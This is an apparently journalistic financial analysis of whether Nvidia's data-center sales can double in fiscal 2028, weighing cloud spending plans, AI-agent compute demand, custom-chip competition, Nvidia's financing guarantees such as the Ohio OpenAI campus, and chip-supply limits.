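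Rental prices are the best evidence for this because customers actually pay them, whereas they can exaggerate their forecasts. A GPU normally loses value as newer ones come out. But in November Kress said that customers were renewing long-term contracts for Hopper GPUs, which are two generations behind Vera Rubin, at up to twice the original price, according to a Chinese translation of the call published by 财联社. Rents for the B300, a recent Blackwell model, had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. These figures come from the company that sells the GPUs, and "up to twice" describes the highest-priced renewals, not the average. Still, Nebius's price increase of about 20 percent in September also suggests strong demand.

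Sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, are also accelerating. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's revenue grew 39.3 percent in the third quarter, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and reached an annual rate of $184 billion. AWS's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

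It is less clear how much of this growth comes from AI. In July, Jassy put AWS's AI business at more than $25 billion a year, at least double its size a year earlier, CFO Dive reports. The AI business made up about 15 percent of AWS's revenue and roughly a quarter to a half of its growth. Jassy argues that AI brings in other business too, because companies that run AI models on AWS also need storage and ordinary computing there.

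Huang went further in August, saying he had heard that data centers were earning back their cost in less than a year. Amazon's accounts don't show a payback that fast. In the twelve months to September, Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, while AWS's annual revenue grew by about $52 billion. At that rate, the extra revenue would take about four years to match the spending, even before running costs. The comparison is a little harsh because some of the money was spent on warehouses and on data centers that have not opened yet. But Amazon is clearly basing its spending partly on revenue it expects later.

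### How much computing agents need

Nvidia's main reason to expect still faster growth is the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Huang said an agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using AI, depending on the problem. A person's question usually takes one answer, while an agent makes a plan, runs a search or a piece of software, reads the result and decides what to do next. Each step runs the model again, often on everything the agent has read so far. Agents can also work around the clock. Huang expects Nvidia, which has about 40,000 employees, to have 400,000 agents one day, or even 4 million.

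He gave no source for the range, and outsiders can't test it against Nvidia's revenue. The company does not report separately what it earns from training AI models and from running them (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

Kress said in November that agents now account for about 80 percent of tokens. Agents still handle only a small share of AI tasks if Huang's range is right. If an agent's task takes 15 times as many tokens as a person's, agents handle about 21 percent of tasks, and giving them the rest would nearly quadruple the total number of tokens. If an agent's task takes 100 times as many, agents handle only about 4 percent of tasks, and token use could grow even more.

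But customers can serve more tokens without buying proportionately more chips. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin produces 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the last Blackwell systems. If customers got anything close to that in ordinary use, they could serve ten times as many tokens with less power and fewer GPUs. Demand for GPUs can double only if cheaper tokens lead people to use far more tokens.

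So far, customers have used more tokens as prices have fallen. Kress said token prices had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May, so usage would have to grow about 2.5-fold to keep sellers' revenue level. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to different models, weekly usage grew about 3.5-fold in three months. OpenRouter serves mainly software developers, who probably took up agents earlier than most people, so usage elsewhere may have grown more slowly.

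Agents are a good reason to expect demand for computing to rise quickly. But a range of 15 to 100, set against a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, is too wide to predict whether customers will want 50 percent more chips next year or 200 percent more. Budgets are a better guide to how many they will want.

### From capital spending to chip orders

Customers now secure their sites two or three years ahead and install the GPUs last, so most of the sites that will take Nvidia's 2027 production must already be under way. A cloud company's capital spending in 2027 will pay both for chips in buildings it has already begun and for land and buildings that will not need chips until later. If the company raised its budget now, much of the effect on chip orders would come in 2028 or 2029.

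Customers can order chips well before delivery. Kress said in August that Nvidia was giving some customers with strong credit longer to pay for large purchases that would ship over several quarters. Once the chips arrived, hyperscalers needed about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026).

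In a shortage, customers have an incentive to ask for more chips than they need in the hope of getting enough, and the extra orders disappear when the shortage ends. According to 财联社, Nvidia charges all customers the same price and allocates chips first to those with sites ready and money in place. That should weed out most exaggerated requests for chips about to ship. It does much less to prevent exaggeration in customers' plans for the year ahead, and those plans were the ones that pointed to a doubling.

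By Huang's figures, Nvidia would receive two-thirds of the cost of a new Vera Rubin site, but it gets a much smaller share of hyperscalers' budgets. It sold hyperscalers about $43 billion of equipment in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, $48.7 billion in the second and $60.1 billion in the third. If they account for the same share of revenue in the fourth quarter as in the third, the year's total will be close to $220 billion. That is about 27 percent of the nearly $800 billion that Kress expected the five largest to spend in 2026. The rest pays for land and buildings for later years, ordinary servers and other companies' AI chips, among other things. Nvidia's share is also smaller because most of what it sold them was Blackwell, which brings in less per gigawatt than Vera Rubin.

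### What the cloud companies plan to spend

Kress's forecast of $1.3 trillion for 2027 is just over 60 percent more than the 2026 figure. She did not name the five companies, which are presumably Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

Kress's total for 2026 looks sound. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon still expects to spend $220 billion this year, up from $128 billion in 2025, and that Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment exceeded $51 billion in the third quarter. If Alphabet spent at that pace all year, the two companies would account for a little over half of Kress's total. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle would need to spend an average of about $125 billion each to make up the rest, far less than Amazon.

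The 2027 figure is harder to confirm. Amazon told investors in October that its spending would rise "significantly" next year, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), but gave no amount. To match the growth Kress expects for the five together, it would have to spend about $357 billion. Its operations brought in $168 billion of cash over the past twelve months, up 29 percent from the year before. Even if that grew by another 29 percent, Amazon would be about $140 billion short and would have to borrow, sell assets or draw on its savings.

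Investors are already uneasy. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September, and its shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading after it reported results. Alphabet's shares also fell sharply after it reported weaker growth than analysts had expected and a larger cash outflow. Neither company announced a spending cut in response, and Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity that Amazon could afford. But shareholders' reaction to heavy spending makes a rise of 60 percent less certain.

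Nvidia answers that cloud companies have already sold much of what they are building. Their backlog is the value of signed contracts for cloud services not yet delivered. Kress put the industry's total at more than $2 trillion in August and $2.5 trillion in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). AWS alone had $578 billion, about three years of revenue at its current rate.

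The backlog makes a sudden collapse in spending unlikely, but it is weak evidence of how many chips Nvidia will sell in 2027. The contracts run for several years and cover storage and ordinary computing as well as AI. Cloud companies can also fulfill some of them with non-Nvidia chips. The contracts also depend on customers being able to pay, and Kress herself said that the leading AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support.

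### Whether the budgets add up to a doubling

If Nvidia's share of hyperscalers' budgets stays the same, its sales to them will grow by just over 60 percent in 2027. Its total data-center revenue can double only if that share rises or other customers buy much more.

Nvidia calls the other group ACIE, for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise. The two groups' recent results below come from S&P Global for August and secwatch.observer for November. The November growth rate for hyperscalers is calculated from the other published figures.

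| | July quarter | Growth on year | October quarter | Growth on year | Growth on quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $48.7 billion | 102% | $60.1 billion | About 71% | 23% |
| All other data-center customers | $40.3 billion | 138% | $47.5 billion | 195% | 18% |
| Total data center | $89.0 billion | 117% | $107.6 billion | 110% | 21% |

According to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026), the total for October was well above the $101.9 billion that analysts had expected. Hyperscalers added $11.4 billion in the quarter and other customers added $7.2 billion, although Kress had predicted in August that the other customers would drive most of the growth.

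Hyperscalers accounted for 56 percent of data-center revenue in the October quarter. If *h* is the growth in sales to them and *r* is the growth in sales to everyone else, total growth is 0.56*h* + 0.44*r*. The table below shows how fast sales to other customers would have to grow in various cases.

| Hyperscalers' 2027 budgets | Nvidia's share of them | Growth needed from other customers for 75% in total | For a doubling |
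|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion | Unchanged | 91% | 147% |
| $1.3 trillion | Up by a tenth | 70% | 127% |
| $1.3 trillion | Up by a quarter | 39% | 96% |
| $1.3 trillion | Down by a tenth | 111% | 168% |
| $1 trillion | Unchanged | 138% | 195% |

Sales to other customers grew by 25 percent in the July quarter and 18 percent in the October quarter. At 18 percent a quarter, they would grow by 94 percent in a year, almost exactly what Nvidia needs for its 75 percent forecast if its share of hyperscalers' budgets holds steady. At 25 percent a quarter, they would grow by 144 percent, just about enough for a doubling. The budgets and the latest sales therefore support Nvidia's formal guidance well, but a doubling requires sales to other customers to return to the faster pace and sustain it for a year.

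These are sales, though, which understate demand when Nvidia can't fill every order. The 18 percent growth may reflect what Nvidia had available to ship. The budgets are consistent with demand doubling but don't imply it.

Hyperscalers' switch to Vera Rubin could by itself raise Nvidia's share of their budgets. If everything else at a one-gigawatt site costs $20 billion with either generation, Nvidia's share of the cost rises from 56 percent with Blackwell to 67 percent with Vera Rubin, an increase of a fifth. That would bring Nvidia much closer to doubling its revenue, but not to doubling the number of GPUs it sells.

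### Amazon, OpenAI and the neoclouds

AWS's order for 2 million more GPUs, the largest that Nvidia announced in August, runs from August 2026 to July 2028. AWS is also buying Vera CPUs, both in systems with Rubin GPUs and on their own.

If deliveries are even, AWS will receive half a million of these GPUs in fiscal 2027, a million in fiscal 2028 and the last half million in fiscal 2029. Sales under this order would double in fiscal 2028, but only because the order started halfway through fiscal 2027. Nvidia has not published how many GPUs AWS was buying before, so the order does not show whether AWS's total purchases will double.

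Its value is also uncertain. A million GPUs a year would cost $71 billion to $113 billion at the earlier estimates of $71,000 per Blackwell GPU and $113,000 per Vera Rubin GPU, which include networking and other equipment. That is between a third and a half of Amazon's capital spending in 2026. If Nvidia was counting dies, the cost would be half as much. The lower figure seems more likely because Amazon also installs large numbers of its own AI chips.

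OpenAI's plans are larger but further off. Its existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, including the site at Portsmouth. At $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, the equipment would be worth $300 billion to $480 billion to Nvidia. Kress did not say how much of the equipment OpenAI would install in 2027.

She did suggest that AI labs would account for much of next year's growth. In November she put the leading labs at about 15 percent of data-center revenue for the current year, or roughly $59 billion. In August she had said that labs Nvidia was helping to finance would contribute about a quarter of its business the following year, which would be about $185 billion on the current forecast. The two statements may not cover exactly the same companies, but if they do, the labs would supply about 40 percent of the revenue growth Nvidia expects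 in fiscal 2028.

That weakens the argument that Nvidia has a broad base of customers. Estrada took the August figures to mean that the company no longer depends solely on the budgets of four or five big technology companies, and Kress pointed to more than $400 billion of venture capital for AI in the first half of 2026, about 70 percent of which goes to computing. But OpenAI and Anthropic alone received 43 percent of all the venture capital raised worldwide in that period, according to Crunchbase figures cited by CFO Dive. Neoclouds also get part of their business from hyperscalers that rent extra capacity. If the labs earned less revenue than expected, orders from labs, neoclouds and hyperscalers could all fall together.

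The labs' revenue has met expectations so far. Kress said in November that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October.

Neoclouds were on course to add about five gigawatts in 2026, bringing their total to eight. To double their purchases in gigawatts, they would have to add another ten in 2027. At Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $600 billion, nearly half of what Kress expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend between them. Neoclouds are much smaller and depend heavily on borrowing, which became harder in the autumn. *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15 to 20 percent in one week of October, and that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 percent. Nvidia's guarantees make it easier for neoclouds to borrow, but at those rates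 they still look unlikely to be able to pay for twice as many chips, even if they want them.

### Custom chips and other competitors

Customers could also want twice as much computing without wanting twice as many Nvidia chips. Hyperscalers design their own AI processors, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, to avoid paying Nvidia's gross margin of roughly 75 percent. Customers that don't design chips can buy GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs.

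Jassy said in October that Amazon, a large Nvidia customer, was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.3 million a year. The AWS order from Nvidia averages one million a year. Amazon's own Trainium chips probably make up a large part of the difference, though earlier Nvidia orders may account for some of it and the two companies may count chips differently. According to 华尔街见闻, customers' spending commitments for Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, were more than 20 times as high as a year earlier. Amazon did not disclose the year-earlier amount.

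On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America noted that two AI labs in which Nvidia has invested, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also designing their own chips, and that OpenAI claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that most such chips only run finished models, and only for one cloud or one service. Nvidia's systems also train models and prepare data, and they are available in every cloud. He said he had "100% confidence" that the labs would keep using Nvidia for much of their computing. He added that customers other than the hyperscalers, who make up half of Nvidia's business, do not buy custom chips because they need someone to supply a complete system.

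Huang's reply is convincing for neoclouds and ordinary businesses. A company that rents GPUs to many customers wants hardware that suits all of them and that it can easily rent out again. The reply is less convincing for hyperscalers, which run some services large enough for a chip built for one purpose to pay for itself. Amazon also plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. That would bring it into the part of the market Huang described as closed to custom chips, but too late to make much difference to fiscal 2028.

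There is little sign yet that Nvidia is losing ground. Its sales to hyperscalers were about 71 percent higher in the October quarter than a year before, and Amazon's capital spending is growing by 72 percent this year. As long as both GPUs and custom chips are scarce, a hyperscaler that installs more Trainium chips will probably still take every GPU it can get. The danger for Nvidia is that by the time it can make enough GPUs, customers whose plans in August implied a doubling may have met part of their needs with custom chips.

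### Sales to China

Nvidia left data-center computing sales to China out of its guidance in both August and November. In the July quarter, it shipped a small number of H200 processors, from the older Hopper generation, to customers based in China under US government licenses. These sales made up less than 1 percent of data-center revenue, or under $900 million, and had lower profit margins than its other products.

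If the US government allowed more sales to China, demand would rise above the level Kress described. Nvidia's total sales would rise less than demand, because any GPUs for China made with the same scarce parts would reduce deliveries to other customers. Huang did not say whether his forecast included China.

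## The objection that Nvidia is helping to pay for its own sales

Part of the demand that Kress described in August comes from customers that can afford so many GPUs only because Nvidia invests in them or backs their debts. Critics call this circular financing. Such orders are weaker evidence of demand than orders that customers pay for from their own earnings. They could also disappear all at once if AI companies could no longer borrow.

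Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on Nvidia systems. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and, at a gross margin of 75 percent, $7.5 billion of gross profit. Buying the shares doesn't reduce its profit, because accountants treat them as an asset, not a cost. In effect, Nvidia has swapped equipment that cost $2.5 billion to make for shares priced at $10 billion, and nobody else has paid for the equipment.

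Real cases are less circular, because the AI labs also have revenue and other investors, and they rent much of their computing from cloud companies instead of buying chips.

### The skeptics' case

Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial, who objected to Nvidia's price increases, also pointed to credit-default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. In July the press reported that Nvidia might guarantee up to $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. According to his note, which Gerut quotes, the annual cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt for five years then rose from $40,000 to $82,000, and the company lost $250 billion of market value. The higher price still implies only about a 1 percent chance of default each year, but investors clearly thought that supporting customers made Nvidia riskier.

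*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the July talks also covered $350 billion of chip financing, and that critics considered the structure circular. In August, Nvidia settled on a guarantee of $105 billion. Fortune (2026) linked the reduction to investors' recurring worry about money circulating within the AI industry. In *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), Axios expected the deal to revive fears of a bubble that could endanger the wider financial system.

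Nvidia concedes part of the objection. In its quarterly report to US regulators, Nvidia (2026) wrote that neoclouds and AI labs cannot yet get the long-term contracts and investment-grade financing they need. (Rating agencies consider investment-grade borrowers unlikely to default.) The company warned that this could slow its revenue growth, and that the results of its guarantees depend on how well its customers perform.

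The skeptics worry most that these customers depend on one another. Neoclouds borrow to buy GPUs and rent many of them to labs, which pay partly with investors' money. A lender that lost confidence in a large lab would have reason to doubt the lab's landlords and cloud suppliers too. Credit can become expensive quickly, as it did for CoreWeave in October.

### How the Ohio deal works

The largest guarantee covers the Portsmouth campus in Ohio. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus and lease it to OpenAI. Rooprai and Bautzer report in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

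SB Energy therefore has to raise the money for the land, power supply and buildings, and will presumably borrow much of it. Nvidia has not said how much SB Energy will borrow, or from whom. Lenders expect to be repaid out of the rent. OpenAI, the tenant, has signed 20-year leases but lacks the credit rating to reassure them that it can pay for that long. Nvidia has promised to cover part of the payments if OpenAI fails to make them, which lets SB Energy borrow partly on the basis of Nvidia's credit.

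In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that this shuts AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus OpenAI is planning. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At a gross margin of 72 percent, the first generation would earn Nvidia more than $105 billion before other costs, if OpenAI could pay for it.

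The guarantee does not cover the GPUs. Nvidia expects OpenAI to build and run the computing systems inside SB Energy's buildings, but has not said who will own the GPUs or lend the money for them. The GPUs would cost far more than the maximum Nvidia could owe on the buildings, and the August deal did not settle how to finance them, which was the subject of the July talks.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, used Nvidia's filing to set out what happens if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent:

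1. SB Energy must try to find another tenant at the same price.
2. If it can't, it must try to sell the site.
3. Nvidia pays the remaining shortfall, up to the cap.
4. OpenAI must repay Nvidia, though this promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

Nvidia says it is backing defined portions of the lease and power payments as well as a specified value for the site. StorageReview likewise describes a guaranteed minimum lease value, with Nvidia covering the gap if OpenAI doesn't pay. Dina's conclusion that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent, is therefore too simple.

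The guarantee grows as SB Energy finishes nine data centers, then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. It ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Although this deal attracted most of the criticism, it has almost no direct effect on whether Nvidia's sales double in 2027. The first data center should open in fiscal 2029, so the campus will take few, if any, of the chips that Nvidia sells in fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027.

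Birmingham thought the market took the reduction in the guarantee from $250 billion to $105 billion to mean "less demand and not less risk", but the terms don't support the claim of less demand. Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI would use all 8 gigawatts planned for the site, of which Nvidia is guaranteeing only the first 4.25. If the July proposal covered the whole campus, the lower capacity covered explains about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction. Nvidia also has an option to support the rest, which would add about $93 billion at the current guarantee's rate per gigawatt.

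### How much support Nvidia gives

On the August call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America put the total of Nvidia's commitments and guarantees at about $500 billion. More than half of that was promised to suppliers. Smaller amounts help customers or the companies that finance them.

| Type of support | Amount in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guarantee for the Ohio campus | Up to $105 billion |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' data-center leases | Up to $3.5 billion |
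| Promises to rent computing from neoclouds | $36 billion |
| Data-center leases that Nvidia expects to pass to others | $20 billion |
| Promised share purchases | $25 billion |
| Shares already owned | $99 billion |

The shares include stakes in companies that aren't customers, and the $99 billion is their value on Nvidia's books, not what Nvidia paid for them. By November the ceiling on guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The Ohio guarantee had not changed, so the others must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October.

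*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. That total seems to exclude the guarantees. Without them, the August total was $422 billion. Supply commitments have grown by $111 billion since then, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

The August ceiling on guarantees was about half of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. The November ceiling is about 28 percent of the revenue expected for fiscal 2027 and roughly equal to Nvidia's net income in the first half of that year. Most of the exposure, however, lies in the future. The Ohio guarantee cannot reach its full amount until the last of the nine data centers opens, which Nvidia expects by 2030.

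The expected loss is also smaller than the maximum exposure. It is the chance of a default, multiplied by the amount guaranteed at the time, multiplied by the share that the lender cannot recover. For illustration, if all nine Ohio data centers were open, OpenAI had a 20 percent chance of defaulting, and new tenants would cover 70 percent of the guaranteed sum, Nvidia's expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.3 × $105 billion, or $6.3 billion.

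The investments are different because Nvidia has already paid for them. According to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI labs, which she called a small fraction of the free cash flow it expected over the same period. She did not define the period. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in all kinds of companies, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. That was about 60 percent of its free cash flow for the half year.

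Nvidia also lends in a simpler way, by giving some investment-grade customers 90 days to a year to pay, instead of having them pay shortly after delivery. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose by 64 percent between January and July, to $63.1 billion, while quarterly revenue rose by 41 percent. Five direct customers owed 70 percent of the $63.1 billion. Late payment by strong companies is a much smaller worry than default by weak ones, but Nvidia counts these sales as revenue before it receives the cash.

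#### Guaranteed income for neoclouds

A lender usually wants a neocloud to rent out its whole data center under one long contract before construction starts. Many neoclouds would rather serve a variety of customers. In the July quarter Nvidia began offering some of them a minimum income instead. The neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent part of the capacity, typically for six years. If another customer offers more, the neocloud can rent the capacity to that customer, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. In exchange for its promise, Nvidia gets a share of the neocloud's revenue above the minimum.

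Kress said that Nvidia "get[s] paid twice", first for the equipment and then from the rent. That is true while GPUs are scarce, but when they are plentiful, the neocloud will hold Nvidia to its promise. Nvidia will then be paying for GPUs it has already sold, just as its sales of new ones weaken.

The $36 billion Nvidia has promised so far is small compared with its sales. At $2.35 to $5.30 per GPU-hour, that would pay for roughly 130,000 to 290,000 GPUs running around the clock for six years. Those GPUs would cost about $9 billion to $21 billion at the earlier estimate of $71,000 per Blackwell GPU with its surrounding equipment, which is less than 3 percent of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028. But the data centers are larger than the part Nvidia has promised to rent, so the promises support more sales than this estimate.

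#### The plan for outside capital

In August Nvidia also announced a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI data centers. Its partners are the investment firms Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR and the bank Goldman Sachs. The partners would decide which projects to finance, and AI labs, neoclouds and other businesses would use the data centers.

The amount is a target to be reached "over time", as Nvidia put it, and customers cannot draw on it today. In August the parties had signed only memorandums of understanding, and Nvidia warned that these might not lead to final agreements. Little of the money can support sales in 2027 unless the firms move quickly.

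Nvidia may guarantee the value of the equipment at the end of some of these deals, for up to 25 percent of a project. If it did this for all $500 billion, it would take on as much as $125 billion of new exposure, more than all its current guarantees. It says it will offer this support only in some cases. Nvidia has not published whether it would bear losses before the investors do. This is important because, if it did, investors could lend quite freely and still be fairly safe.

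### Nvidia's defense

Kress raised the accusation herself in August, telling analysts, "We know some will call this circular financing." She disagreed, arguing that the labs have proven technology and rapidly growing use, that the investments would earn excellent returns, and that Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use the same equipment. Huang said his only regret about investing in the labs was that he "didn't invest more and sooner".

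The shortage of GPUs gives Nvidia a better argument than either of them made, because a company that cannot fill its orders has no need to pay for extra ones. Some other customer would probably have paid cash for each GPU that Nvidia helps a lab to buy, so Nvidia is probably not using circular financing to hide weak demand in 2026. A more plausible motive is to win large customers for the long term, before they commit their data centers to AMD or to their own chips, and the exclusivity in Ohio fits that motive well. Skeptics can fairly answer that some of the unfilled orders come from companies that depend on Nvidia's support.

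In its own list of questions and answers, Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." If that plan works, Nvidia will pay nothing. But Nvidia is also an investor in OpenAI, and money from investors and customers goes into the same accounts. Nvidia's answer would be more convincing if OpenAI could cover its rent from revenue alone, and the guarantee exists because lenders aren't sure it can.

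#### Whether lenders judge each project independently

Kress said that independent lenders examine every neocloud project on its merits, and that Nvidia makes no loans. Nvidia says much the same about the $500 billion plan, which it presents as an answer to the charge of circular financing. Outside lenders add a check because they lose money if they misjudge a project, but the check would be stronger if Nvidia gave no guarantees.

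But if Nvidia guarantees a neocloud a minimum income, the lender needs to know less about the neocloud's customers and more about Nvidia's finances, which are excellent. Kress acknowledged this when she said that the minimum income "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project". So a loan to a neocloud is good evidence of demand for the part of the data center that Nvidia doesn't guarantee, but weak evidence of demand for the rest.

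#### Whether other customers could take over the equipment

Because every large cloud uses Nvidia's systems, a lender that repossesses them has many possible buyers. A chip that Amazon or Google designed for its own data centers would be much harder to resell. Nvidia points out that customers still rent its A100, introduced in 2020. It also reports that the price of renting an H100, a Hopper GPU, on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

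If one lab failed during a shortage like this one, others would quickly take its GPUs. The buildings would be harder to fill, because they can't be moved. OpenAI's first 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio is nearly as much as all of Nvidia's neocloud partners together expected to add in 2026. SB Energy could offer the nine data centers to different tenants, but every tenant would have to want Nvidia's systems in southern Ohio.

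The rental prices were also set during a shortage, so they don't show what the GPUs would rent for in a general downturn. Several labs and neoclouds would then give up GPUs at the same time, and the companies that might have taken them would be cutting back too. If the downturn raised the chance of default in the Ohio example above from 20 to 50 percent and reduced the share recovered from 70 to 30 percent, the expected loss would rise from $6.3 billion to about $37 billion.

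Nvidia could afford that, since even the full $105 billion would be less than it earned in the first half of fiscal 2027. Kress and Huang therefore have the stronger case that the guarantees could not ruin the company. But a downturn would also reduce the value of Nvidia's shares in AI companies, after gains on them supplied 17 percent of its pre-tax income in the first half of fiscal 2027. It could not quickly sell many of these shares, because $36.9 billion of its holdings in listed companies were under temporary restrictions in July.

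Moving equipment to new customers also doesn't help Nvidia reach the sales Huang forecast. If a failed lab's GPUs go to another company, that company needs fewer new ones. Easier reuse makes lenders safer, but it also means more competition between used GPUs and the new ones Nvidia is trying to sell.

### How much of the forecast growth depends on this support

The labs that Nvidia helps to finance should bring in about $185 billion in fiscal 2028, a quarter of the total. Kress said the other customers would be investment-grade or backed by a company that is. Nvidia is investment-grade, and she did not say whether a neocloud backed only by Nvidia would count.

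The labs would not cancel all $185 billion of orders if Nvidia withdrew its help, since they have growing revenue and other investors. Losing some of those orders might not reduce Nvidia's sales. Customers plan to buy about $106 billion more equipment than Nvidia expects to be able to supply, so other customers could take that much if the labs gave it up.

The table below assumes that customers' plans still imply a doubling and that Nvidia can supply no more than it forecast in November.

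| What happens to orders in fiscal 2028 | Remaining demand | Nvidia's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers keep to their plans | $847 billion | $741 billion | 75% |
| Supported labs cancel half | $754 billion | $741 billion | 75% |
| Supported labs cancel everything | $662 billion | $662 billion | 56% |
| Supported labs cancel everything and other customers cut by 20% | $530 billion | $530 billion | 25% |
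| Supported labs cancel everything and other customers cut by 36% | $424 billion | $424 billion | 0% |

Nvidia could therefore lose more than half of the orders from the labs it supports and still meet its formal guidance, as long as other customers didn't cut their orders too. But to double its revenue, even with unlimited supply, Nvidia would need those labs to buy everything they planned, or other customers to buy more.

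The last two rows describe what the skeptics fear, and they are the hardest to assess. Hyperscalers and neoclouds buy some of their GPUs to serve the same labs, so they could plausibly cut their orders by 20 percent if the labs ran short of money. The published accounts don't show how likely that is. Nvidia does not break down its sales by the final user of each GPU. It also has not named the second large lab whose borrowing for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing it plans to support, or said how much the supported labs would buy without its help.

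Huang said in August that two of the labs Nvidia has invested in would probably go public. They would then have to publish regular accounts, and investors could see how much of the labs' spending on computing comes from customers and how much from new capital.

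## Whether suppliers can make twice as many chips

Nvidia can fill orders only as fast as its suppliers can make the parts. A finished system needs all its parts, so the scarcest one limits how many systems Nvidia can ship. If suppliers delivered 60 percent more processors but only 35 percent more memory, Nvidia could ship only 35 percent more GPUs.

Kress expects the shortage to last until at least the end of fiscal 2028. On 1 December she said that demand still exceeded supply, EconoTimes reports. If demand is just enough to double Nvidia's revenue but supply stays short all year, revenue will grow by less than that. Her view of supply therefore counts against the most ambitious reading of Huang's forecast.

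### How suppliers make a GPU system

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, printing many copies of a chip at once on a round silicon wafer. Vera Rubin systems use two generations of TSMC's process, 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), a reprint of Nvidia's announcement. Because the Rubin GPU needs the newer 3-nanometer lines and Blackwell GPUs come from older ones, Nvidia needs both more wafers and different ones in 2027.

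In the middle case above, revenue growth of 75 percent means about 32 percent more GPUs in total. But Rubin output grows about sevenfold, to nearly five million GPUs, while Blackwell output falls by more than half.

A wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of Rubin's, and each GPU uses two. If 50 of them work, Nvidia would need about 16,000 wafers a month for its Rubin GPUs. TSMC makes several times as many 3-nanometer wafers for all its customers. It could probably supply far more Rubin dies by giving Nvidia wafers that would otherwise become phone processors or other companies' AI chips, but it has orders to fill for those chips too.

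Next, the processor dies have to be joined to their memory. TSMC's method is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Machines place the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then mount the assembly on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the rest of the computer. A mistake at this stage can ruin working processors and memory.

Nvidia is also adding capacity through two specialist packaging companies, Amkor and SPIL. *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in July to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in Arizona. But Amkor aims to finish its packaging expansion at the end of 2028, according to *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is eleven months after fiscal 2028 ends.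 Much of the new capacity may therefore come too late for Huang's forecast.

The clearest target is for substrates. In October Nvidia said that agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Ibiden and Unimicron would raise substrate capacity to 2.5 times its current level over three years, or by 36 percent a year if growth were steady. In November, Nvidia (2026) announced further agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and another supplier, Kinsus, to add capacity and expand production at existing factories, which is usually faster than building new ones.

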